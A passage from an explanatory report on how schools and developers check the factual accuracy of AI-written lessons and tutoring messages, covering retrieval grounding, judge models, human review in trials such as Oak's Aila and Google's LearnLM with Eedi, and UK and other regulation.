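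Models also differ in how well they detect that a passage doesn't contain the answer. The model in *In RAG We Trust?* declined to answer all 147 times it received true but off-topic passages. In *Learning with Caution*, Raj, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models a harder test using SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions that includes many written to look answerable when they aren't. The researchers told the models to rely only on the passage and return a blank if it lacked the answer.

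Mistral 7B left 31% of the unanswerable questions blank, DeepSeek 7B 50%, Llama 3 8B 58% and Falcon3 7B 75%. The average was 53.5%, so the models answered nearly half of the questions they should have declined. Larger current models would probably do better. But SQuAD pairs these questions with passages that are on topic and lack the answer, which is a fairer test of a school program than off-topic passages are, because a failed search usually returns something on the right subject.

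### Aila

England has a public system that works partly in this way. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) describes Aila, a lesson-planning assistant that Oak National Academy launched in September 2024. Oak, which the Department for Education set up after the COVID-19 pandemic, provides free lessons written by teachers. Aila is for teachers, who can change its text before pupils see it.

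Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, a public record from December 2024, explains how Aila bases new lessons on existing ones. A teacher enters a subject, an age group or a title, and Aila compares vectors to find similar lessons among Oak's collection of about 10,000. A separate program ranks the results, and the teacher can pick one as the basis for the new lesson, a step Oak calls "content anchoring". Having a teacher choose the source should catch many search failures, since she will see at once that a lesson on electromagnets is wrong for seven-year-olds.

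Anchoring is optional, though, and it doesn't guarantee that what the model adds is correct. Oak lists as benefits of Aila that teachers can ask it to lower the reading level or change the setting to suit the school's location. Both changes move the text away from the lesson that Oak's teachers checked. Simplifying can remove a necessary qualifier such as "most", and models are least reliable on local details.

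The best evaluation of Aila so far, the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, measured lesson preparation time. Researchers randomly assigned teachers of 7- to 11-year-olds in 86 schools to use Aila or avoid it for ten weeks in autumn 2025. Those with Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week preparing lessons, compared with 3.3 hours for the others, a saving of about 49 minutes. Independent teachers judged the Aila group's resources to be no worse.

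That is reassuring about general quality, but the published findings don't include a count of factual errors. Both groups could use other AI tools, so the trial didn't compare grounded text with ungrounded text or with text that teachers wrote themselves. The Aila group used Aila for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, so any effect on accuracy would be hard to detect.

Oak had the material for a more direct comparison. In *Auto-Evaluation*, Clark, Dowland and colleagues (2024) assembled 2,249 lessons that users had made with Aila and 2,736 that Aila had produced without user input or anchoring. They used the lessons to test an automatic judge and left comparing different uses of retrieval for later work.

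### Where the figure of 92% came from

The most widely repeated British figure for grounding seems to rest on a misunderstanding. In August 2024 the UK government announced a £3 million store of lesson plans, curriculum documents and similar material for AI companies to use. Its announcement, *Teachers to get more trustworthy AI tech*, cited tests in which this kind of data raised accuracy from 67% to 92%. Schools Week's *3m government AI content store to help teachers plan lessons* repeated the numbers, and Clark and colleagues then cited them as evidence for retrieval-augmented generation.

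The numbers appear to come from the UK government's *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education* (2024), a technical report on a trial program that marked the writing of 8- and 9-year-olds. The company Faculty built the program and tested it on 47 sentences written by a GPT model, each with one deliberate mistake in spelling, punctuation or grammar. A result counted as correct if the program located the mistake and matched it to the right part of the national curriculum.

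| Stage | Accuracy given | Correct | Wrong place or type | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional grammar checker | 33% | 12 | 14 | 21 |
| GPT added | 67% | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| Better matching rules | 85% | 38 | 7 | 2 |
| Further improvements | 92% | 43 | 4 | 0 |

The rise from 67% to 92% therefore measures how well a program classified language mistakes, not whether a model gives children accurate facts about topics such as magnets. The improvement came from better rules, a better way of locating each mistake, and fuller definitions of the curriculum's requirements, with examples. Those definitions are a kind of targeted data, so the government's claim has some basis, but the program was already matching mistakes to the curriculum when it scored 67%. The final score is also based on only 47 sentences, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%.

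Faculty tried retrieval but rejected it. The search matched the subject of the essay, so it often returned parts of the curriculum unrelated to the pupil's mistake. For example, a child who writes that "the fair was too expensive" has confused "fair" with "fare", but her essay about a day out won't resemble the curriculum's paragraph on words that sound alike.

### The content store and other school systems

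Work on the content store has moved slowly. It was still preparing for public testing in February 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Pupils* (2026). Under the Department for Education's *Advanced Support Programme* (2026), five organisations are gathering evidence on the store from June to December 2026, but their projects are not allowed to involve AI tutors or chatbots for pupils. The programme's evidence will therefore not cover tools that show a model's text to children without a teacher in between.

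Few results from the store have been published. The department held events in June 2025 to test how the store's content affected AI performance, but the UK government's *AI in education* gives no figures. Faculty's *Innovating EdTech with AI* claims that one team's tool for marking English exams at age 16 became 32% more accurate with the store's data. Faculty is a company describing an event it helped to run, and its result again concerns marking. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the government had assessed how incorrect information in AI resources affects children's attainment. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Education* (2026), mentioned the store, safety standards and trials of AI tutoring, but no assessment.

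Companies' own figures need similar care. CENTURY, which sells learning software, announced "97% accuracy" for its question-writing tool, based on 97.67% of outputs in early use being "of the required content and level". In the company's example, GPT-4o pitched a question on gravity too high for primary pupils until it received CENTURY's data. This shows a better reading level, but a question at the right level can still have a false answer in the key.

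Academic systems are more open about their methods but often very small. *TeachMateGPT* (2026) describes a system that writes test questions in Bangla from science textbooks for Class 8, roughly ages 13 to 14. The system declines when the passages it finds are inadequate, as it did for two of the 16 requests used to test it. Three teachers rated the full system above versions with one part removed. Even if every answer had been perfect, 16 requests would be too few to rule out a true error rate of 17%.

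*TRACE* (2026) reported a larger effect outside schools, in a program that recommends public services from a directory. The share of recommended services that weren't in the directory fell from 10.5% to 2.1%, averaged over several models, as the researchers gave the directory more structure. A textbook publisher could do something similar by labelling each passage with its topic and age group. But checking a lesson is harder than checking whether a service is in a directory, because a sentence about magnets can draw on the right page and still be wrong.

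### Comparing each statement with a source

A machine can also check text after a model has written it. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Educational Tools* (Peltekova, Miteva and Patias, 2026) describes a common method that breaks an answer into single claims and compares each one with a trusted source. For example, the sentence "Magnets pull iron, so they pick up nails, needles and gold rings" contains four claims. A textbook passage that says only that magnets pull iron supports the first claim but doesn't mention nails, needles or gold rings.

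The checker needs a rule for such cases. A strict rule flags everything the source doesn't support, so it catches the gold rings but also wrongly flags the nails and needles. A lenient rule flags only what the source contradicts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a lenient rule to reward a model during training. An answer can pass even if it adds information that the document neither supports nor contradicts, so the model isn't penalized for true additions. On a worksheet, the same rule would pass the gold rings and also the invented diary of the baker's apprentice, since no textbook contradicts it.

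When most sentences are true, a checker can flag more true sentences than false ones, even if it wrongly flags only a small share of the true ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sentences are false, and that a checker flags 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. It will flag 40 false sentences and 95 true ones, so fewer than a third of its flags will mark real errors. A teacher who keeps finding false alarms may stop following up flags. She may also trust the ten false sentences it missed more than she would have without the checker.

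More precise flags would reduce the work of checking. *SOPO* (2026) trains a model to mark which words are wrong instead of judging a whole answer. A teacher who sees only "gold rings" underlined can check that phrase in seconds.

### A second model as judge

Oak's automatic judge is a language model that scores Aila's lessons on 24 criteria, including whether the answers to questions are factual. Clark and colleagues compared it with teachers on a different criterion, whether the wrong options in a multiple-choice question are close enough to the right one to make pupils think. Nineteen teachers and GPT-4o scored 311 questions from 1 to 5. The researchers then rewrote the judge's instructions using the reasons the teachers had given, and ran it again.

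| Judge's score compared with the teacher's | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 19% | 27% |
| Lower | 75% | 62% |
| Higher | 6% | 11% |
| At least three points apart | 24% | 16% |

The new instructions helped, but the judge's scores still differed from the teacher's on almost three questions in four. There were fewer false alarms, where the judge gave a low score and the teacher a high one. But misses, where the reverse happened, nearly doubled, from 19 questions to 33. Clark and colleagues consider a strict judge safer because it is more likely to flag real problems.

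The improvement may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers seem to have tested the new instructions on the same questions they had used to develop them. Only one teacher scored each question, so nobody knows how often two teachers would have agreed. How tempting a wrong option is depends partly on taste, so a judge may do better on plain facts, but Clark and colleagues did not publish that comparison.

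A judge can also miss factual errors that it shares with the model that wrote the lesson. The version of GPT-4o that judged the lessons was the same one that Oak's record lists as writing them. If it has learned something false, it may write the claim into a lesson and then approve it. Two models from different companies share this problem to a lesser degree, because their developers trained them on much of the same web. If the only page about a village bridge wrongly calls it Roman, both will have learned the error.

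A judge model that shares the writer model's errors can miss many more false sentences. Suppose the writer produces 100 false sentences, and a judge with unrelated weaknesses misses 20% of them, so 20 get through. If the judge instead has the same error as the writer in half of the cases, it misses all 50 of those and 20% of the other 50, so 60 get through.

Comparing two answers works best for catching guesses. If the date of a flood was missing from a model's training data, the model will probably make up a different date each time, so its answers will disagree. When Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question twice, discarding the answers that disagreed removed about two-thirds of its errors. The remaining third were consistent across both answers. Giving the judge the textbook passage should help with those, because it can then compare two texts instead of relying on its training.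 But the judge is then only as reliable as the passage, and an outdated textbook will mislead both the writer and the judge.

### Running code

For arithmetic, a developer can have the language model write a short program and let the computer run it to calculate the answer. This gives correct results even for the long multiplication that ChatGPT got wrong. A publisher could use the same method to quickly recalculate every sum in an answer key.

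The computer checks only the calculation it receives. For example, a problem might read, "Sam has 12 sweets and eats a quarter of them. How many are left?" If the model turns this into 12 × ¼, the computer will correctly return 3, but the answer to the problem is 9. Checking the result also won't expose the faulty method of crossing out the sixes in 16/64, because 16/64 does equal 1/4. To catch that error, someone has to make the program test the same method on other fractions, such as 13/39.

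Simple code can also compare text with a list. A few lines would reject any map label that isn't the name of an American state, or any word in a beginner's passage that uses letters the class hasn't learned. Faculty's marking program classified a mistake as a prefix error if correcting it meant swapping one prefix for another on the curriculum's list. After the developers improved such rules, they put every mistake they handled in the right category, though some harder ones went to GPT instead. The developers concluded that the most useful tools would combine fixed rules with AI.

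### Tests before release

Checks on single answers can miss patterns that appear only across hundreds of them, so developers also test the whole system before teachers or pupils use it. Oak runs its automatic judge on new versions of Aila and on alternative models. The UK government is working with teachers on example classroom conversations and scoring criteria for AI tutors, according to its *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*.

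A test's contents matter as much as its score. Each of Faculty's 47 sentences contained a mistake, so the test could measure how many mistakes the program missed but not how often it would flag a correct sentence. A test for a textbook program should include questions whose answers aren't in the book, questions with a false premise, and requests to simplify a passage that contains a qualifier such as "most" or "except".

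The number of test questions matters too. If a system answers 100 questions without an error, its true error rate could still be about 3%. To show that the rate is probably below 1%, a developer needs about 300 correct answers in a row, on questions like those children ask. The developer has to repeat the test whenever the model behind the system changes.

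## Review by teachers, schools and publishers

A program that answers 300 test questions correctly can still get the next one wrong, so schools also rely on people to read AI-written text before children do. A teacher may check a worksheet, a tutor may approve each message in an online chat, and an editor or government examiner may check a textbook before schools can buy it. These reviewers have very different amounts of time. A tutor has a pupil waiting for a reply, and a teacher may have ten minutes the evening before the lesson. An editor may have months, and can ask the author where a date came from.

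A reviewer can be useful without catching every error. Suppose a worksheet makes 25 factual statements, each with a 1% chance of being false. About 22% of such worksheets would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁵). If a reviewer catches 70% of errors, the chance that each statement is still false after review falls to 0.3%, and the share of worksheets with an error falls to about 7% (1 − 0.997²⁵).

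A second reviewer who caught 70% of the remaining errors would lower the share to about 2%. She would probably catch fewer, because the errors the first reviewer missed are likely to be harder to spot. The 1% and the 70% are both made up, and a real figure for the 70% would be particularly hard to get.

### Tutors who approved every message

Google's trial with Eedi, an online maths platform used by hundreds of British secondary schools, produced one of the most detailed records of people checking AI text for pupils. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on the trial, which involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools in May and June 2025.

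Pupils received help when they got the first question of a short unit wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a hint that Eedi had written in advance for that mistake, and 74 to have a live chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether the tutor would work alone or supervise LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. In supervised chats, LearnLM drafted every message and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, had to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it as their own. Pupils knew that tutors might use AI, but both kinds of chat looked the same on screen.

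The table shows how often pupils succeeded after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| | Same question, second try | Any later question in the unit | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat were much better than a hint at helping pupils correct a mistake. LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage over tutors alone on the next unit is less certain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial can't show what LearnLM would have achieved unsupervised, because a tutor read every message first.

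Tutors approved 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts (74%) without changes. Many of their edits were tiny, such as deleting an emoji. The most common reason for an edit was pacing (44%), often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had found the answer. Another 34% of edits made a message clearer or fitted it better to the problem, though the draft wasn't necessarily false. For example, one tutor replaced a question about the meaning of subtracting 0 from 20 with "So how many students are in the class?"

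### The five errors

After the trial, the researchers reported five factual errors, about 0.1% of all drafts. One LearnLM draft contained a question about how the highest common factor of 6 and 9 came to 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to 3. Another had the Chinese word for "triangle" in an English message. In a third, the tutor changed a request for three numbers to a request for two. The last two errors were about probability. One draft gave the pupil's choice as "Certain", which the tutor corrected to "Impossible", and the other gave the value of option C as 0.3 instead of 0.5.

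Most of these errors were false statements about the pupil's answer or a detail of the exercise. A pupil would have a fair chance of noticing them, because she would know, for example, that she had clicked "Impossible" and not "Certain". None was like a false explanation of winter, which a pupil could believe for years.

Two expert tutors flagged the errors while checking how the researchers had classified the edits. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had done the first round of classification. Although the paper describes an audit of all 3,617 drafts, this search covered only the 926 that tutors had edited or rewritten. Any false message that a tutor approved unchanged would be among the other 2,691, which were not searched. Tutors had therefore already caught all five errors, and the audit doesn't show how many they missed.

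The true number of errors was probably still small. If tutors caught 70% of them, LearnLM made about seven. If tutors caught only 15%, the share that adults reported when they learned statistics from a faulty chatbot, LearnLM made about 33, or 0.9% of its drafts.

LearnLM's task also left little room for factual mistakes. Its instructions included the question, the pupil's wrong answer, the likely misconception and an explanation of the correct answer. It had to write short messages, ask one question at a time and not reveal the answer. A message such as "What's 2x − 10x?" makes no claim that could be false. A 300-word passage on the Great Fire of London might make 25 claims about dates, streets and people, and its writer may have no answer key. The researchers say that the trial offers limited evidence about subjects such as history and literature.

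Google and Eedi employees designed the trial, ran it and wrote the report, and both companies stand to gain from a good result. Random assignment limits how far that interest could affect the learning results, but not the error count, which depended on where the researchers looked. An outside team could check the count by having maths teachers review a random sample of a few hundred approved messages.

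### How many errors teachers catch

No study found so far has put false statements into primary worksheets and counted how many teachers notice. The closest experiments asked teachers to check an AI program's scores. In *EduPanel* (July 2026), Dong, Lin and Lee had 12 people with teaching experience review a program's ratings of 12 teaching videos on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers had secretly changed some ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale. Reviewers caught 44% of the 26 changes that counted and wrongly objected to 10% of the valid ratings.

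If teachers caught 44% of false statements, about 13% of the worksheets in the earlier example would still have an error. However, the reviewers in this experiment had several advantages. They had already rated each video, the instructions warned them that the program could be wrong, and the researchers kept only changes that someone could detect from the video alone. On the other hand, a rating is partly a matter of opinion, so a teacher with the textbook open might spot a wrong date more easily.

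*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on whether an AI label makes teachers less willing to correct a mistake. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, beside a list of which of the pupil's five answers were correct. One version had four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8, and the other had one, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had suggested the mark and others that an algorithm had.

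When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an algorithm. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.3 points, or 22%. The label made no clear difference when the suggested mark was too generous. Teachers under 51 and those who described themselves as good with technology were among the groups that most clearly deferred to the algorithm.

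The size of the gap in both groups mattered more than the label. The suggested mark was three points too low, and the teachers corrected only about half of that error, even though they could almost read the answer off the list. Goulas and colleagues conclude that experts who miss visible mistakes are even less likely to catch subtle ones in AI-written lessons. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Teachers can choose a mark between the suggested one and their own, but a teacher who knows that whales aren't fish has no reason to partly accept the claim that they are.

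Teachers' general impressions of accuracy don't show how often they detect errors. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), 25 teachers rated AI answers and web search results for questions that teachers in Sierra Leone had asked. They judged that 10% of the AI answers and 31% of the search results contained inaccurate information. The researchers separately confirmed at least three hallucinations among the 100 AI answers. The 10% figure doesn't show whether the teachers caught these, because it would be the same if they had doubted ten sound answers and accepted all three hallucinations.

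Trainee teachers also seem to judge text partly by surface features. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainees each read feedback on a maths learning goal and guessed whether an expert, another trainee or a language model had written it. They recognised the model's feedback only 36% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and their answers depended on the feedback's length instead of its quality. But they made more use of the better feedback, so they could benefit from good text without knowing who wrote it.

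### When almost everything is right

A reviewer who rarely finds an error has little reason to keep looking. If 1% of statements are false, a teacher who catches 70% of errors finds one about every six worksheets. If the model improved and only 0.1% were false, she would find one about every 57 worksheets and could check for months without finding any.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people used a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, they missed it 55% of the time, and they did worse overall than people who had no aid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort,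 or when they viewed AI more favourably.

The extra effort matters in schools because teachers can approve a worksheet without doing anything, but to correct a doubtful date they have to look it up and retype the sentence. Trust may also grow with use. Over the seven weeks of the LearnLM trial, tutors' average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5, and one tutor said she became disappointed when a session had no AI suggestions. The platform logged every decision, so the researchers could compare how often tutors edited drafts in the first and last weeks.

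Less careful checking could even cancel out an improvement in the model. Suppose a new version cuts the share of false statements from 1% to 0.5%, but the teacher checks less carefully and catches only 30% of them instead of 70%. The share of false statements that reach pupils would rise from 0.3% to 0.35%. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens with worksheets.

A low rate of editing by reviewers is hard to interpret. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) examined a system for schools in India in which reviewers, called curators, checked AI-written lesson plans before teachers used them. The curators corrected some factual inaccuracies but changed little overall, which the researchers take as a sign that the plans were generally reliable. They may be right, but curators who had stopped reading closely would also have changed little.

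### Checking outside one's own subject

A teacher can notice a false statement only if she knows the subject or looks it up. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes a teacher who had AI write a twelve-question paper, compared it with the textbook and found that only three or four questions matched. He kept using AI because this comparison made it useful to him. Another teacher warned that AI can give incorrect content a polished structure, and that someone without a grounding in the subject would pass it on to pupils. A third made it a rule to read the original text first and use AI only after understanding the topic.

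That rule is hard to follow in a primary school, where one teacher usually covers most subjects. A teacher with a degree in English may teach magnets, the Romans and coastal erosion in the same week. She will notice if a worksheet calls a whale a fish, but she may well believe, as many adults do, that winter happens because the Earth is farther from the Sun, and approve a worksheet that says so.

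The person who can check a local fact may be a neighbour instead of a specialist. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes workshops where a teacher in Hawai'i reported AI output with incorrect facts about Hawaiian history. A teacher who had just moved to the islands might have approved the same text.

Teachers vary in how much they check AI-generated material. One of the 22 American teachers interviewed for *Relief or displacement?* (2025) reported fact-checking almost everything before posting it, and others called it unacceptable to use an AI lesson plan without reviewing it. In *Balancing beliefs*, 51% of trainee teachers listed biased or false information among the drawbacks of AI for teachers, and one feared that colleagues would paste in whole lessons unread. These findings rely on what people say they do or expect others to do, and teachers have some reason to sound careful in an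 interview.

### What the rules require

In England, the standards for companies contain much less about accuracy than the advice to teachers. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards updated in January 2026, is mainly for companies that supply schools. It is guidance, but it lists laws that may also apply. It sets detailed expectations about harmful content, privacy, emotional dependence and pupils who ask AI to do their work, but no standard for factual accuracy.

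The closest expectations are that a product should "consistently perform as intended", should not mislead its users or show unjustified confidence, and should be tested enough before each new release. Suppliers should also have evidence for their claims. A company could claim to meet these expectations without counting errors, though a conscientious one could take them as a reason to measure its error rate.

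The Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (October 2023 version) calls for teachers to use professional judgement to check all AI output for accuracy. It says that responsibility for a finished document stays with the person who produced it and their organisation, and that people can sense-check a result only if they have knowledge to compare it with. The paper is policy, not law. The department's training module *Interacting with generative AI in education* (2025) covers the reasons for checking, and the BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says* reports the same advice to check results every time. Under this advice, if a supplier's program writes that magnets pull all metals, the teacher is responsible for finding the error.

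Schools in England must follow the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education* (2026), which sets out their legal duties to protect pupils. In *KCSIE 2026*, a guide for teachers, Peters (2026) lists AI-generated misinformation and pupils' unquestioning reliance on AI among the risks that schools should now consider. She adds that the department's guidance creates no completely new duty. The guidance is about pupils' safety and doesn't set an accuracy standard for worksheets.

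By August 2026, 37 US states had published AI guidance, according to *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, an Associated Press report by Gecker and Bynum (2026). Schools can use the guidance as a blueprint, but it isn't binding. Utah goes further with a law that requires school districts to have an AI policy by July 2027, but a district can have a policy without setting any standard of accuracy.

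Much of the American effort goes into training. At a session in Charleston, South Carolina, an instructor had an AI tool draw a map of the world, and teachers laughed when it labelled Egypt "Sopth" and Mali "Mail". The map was a memorable warning, but it gave teachers no practice in spotting plausible errors. The district's course for older pupils teaches them to verify every fact they get from AI.

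*AI, Expert or Peer?* describes the European Union's binding AI Act as putting teachers in charge of using high-risk AI safely, which means they have to be able to assess its output. High-risk uses in education include admissions and marking, so a program that only writes worksheets would normally fall outside the category.

Guidelines issued by China's education ministry in May 2025 say that primary pupils should not use open-ended AI text generation on their own. This restriction reduces how often children see answers that no adult has seen, but it does not make teachers' AI-written worksheets more accurate. Some American teachers have reached a similar view without a rule. *Beyond Text* (Tseng, Lam and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the 12 educators in its workshops wanted to build activities with AI themselves instead of giving pupils direct access, because they doubted that younger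 children could evaluate the output.

Textbook approval is the strictest form of review where it exists. In Japan, schools must use textbooks that the education ministry has approved, and its examiners check for factual errors. Such a rule applies to the finished book, whether a person or a model drafted it. England has no equivalent. Even in Japan, the rule covers textbooks, which editors have already read several times, but not worksheets that teachers make themselves.

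### Whether review saves work

AI can save teachers time even when they have to review its output, because correcting a draft is often faster than writing one. In the English trial of Aila, teachers who used the lesson-planning assistant saved about 49 minutes a week. After the LearnLM trial, the researchers ran a small simulation in which six tutors chatted with six colleagues who played pupils. Supervised chats took 5.1 minutes, compared with 3.9 for ordinary ones, but each tutor could handle more chats at once. The researchers estimate that this would raise a tutor's output from 35 to 41 chats an hour and cut the cost of each by about 14%.

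That extra output leaves less time for checking. Chats in the trial averaged about eight turns, so a tutor handling 41 chats an hour would have roughly 11 seconds per turn. That may be enough time to approve "What's 2x − 10x?", but not to verify a claim about the Great Fire.

Other researchers argue that AI moves work around without removing it. For *When the prompting stops*, Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson (2025) interviewed 57 teachers in Sweden and Australia, who described doing a lot of work to review and repair AI output. Duggan reports in *Teachers spend 'ironic' amount of time re-working AI material* that much of this work went beyond fact-checking. For example, an Australian legal studies teacher found that AI missed how the state of Victoria defines the principles of justice. *Fixing teachers' problems?* (Ljungqvist, Sonesson and Selwyn, 2026) treats this often hidden work as a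 form of repair and maintenance.

Punya Mishra's *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* (2025) cites these interviews as a reason to worry about new teachers, who may lack the experience to make such repairs. The interviews show that teachers do this work, but not how long it takes, so they can't show that it takes more time than AI saves. Teachers also have to adapt worksheets from colleagues or websites to their classes.

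Whether a teacher saves time by using AI depends heavily on how she checks its output. Suppose she needs 40 minutes to write a 25-statement worksheet herself, and five minutes to get one from a model. If she knows the subject and can judge each statement in ten seconds, the total is about nine minutes. If she looks up every statement and each takes a minute, the total is 30 minutes, which still saves ten. At two minutes each, it is 55 minutes, 15 more than writing the worksheet herself, although she would also need longer than 40 minutes to write about an unfamiliar subject. A teacher who doesn't check at all saves the most time, so a survey that records only minutes saved doesn't show whether a teacher worked efficiently or carelessly.

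Much of the burden of checking comes from duplicated work. If 200 teachers each generate a worksheet on magnets and spend 25 minutes checking it, they spend 83 hours in total, and many of them are not science specialists. A publisher or public body could instead have two science teachers each spend a full day on one worksheet and then share it with all 200. An error the two reviewers missed would reach every class, but a correction from any one of the 200 teachers could fix it for the rest.
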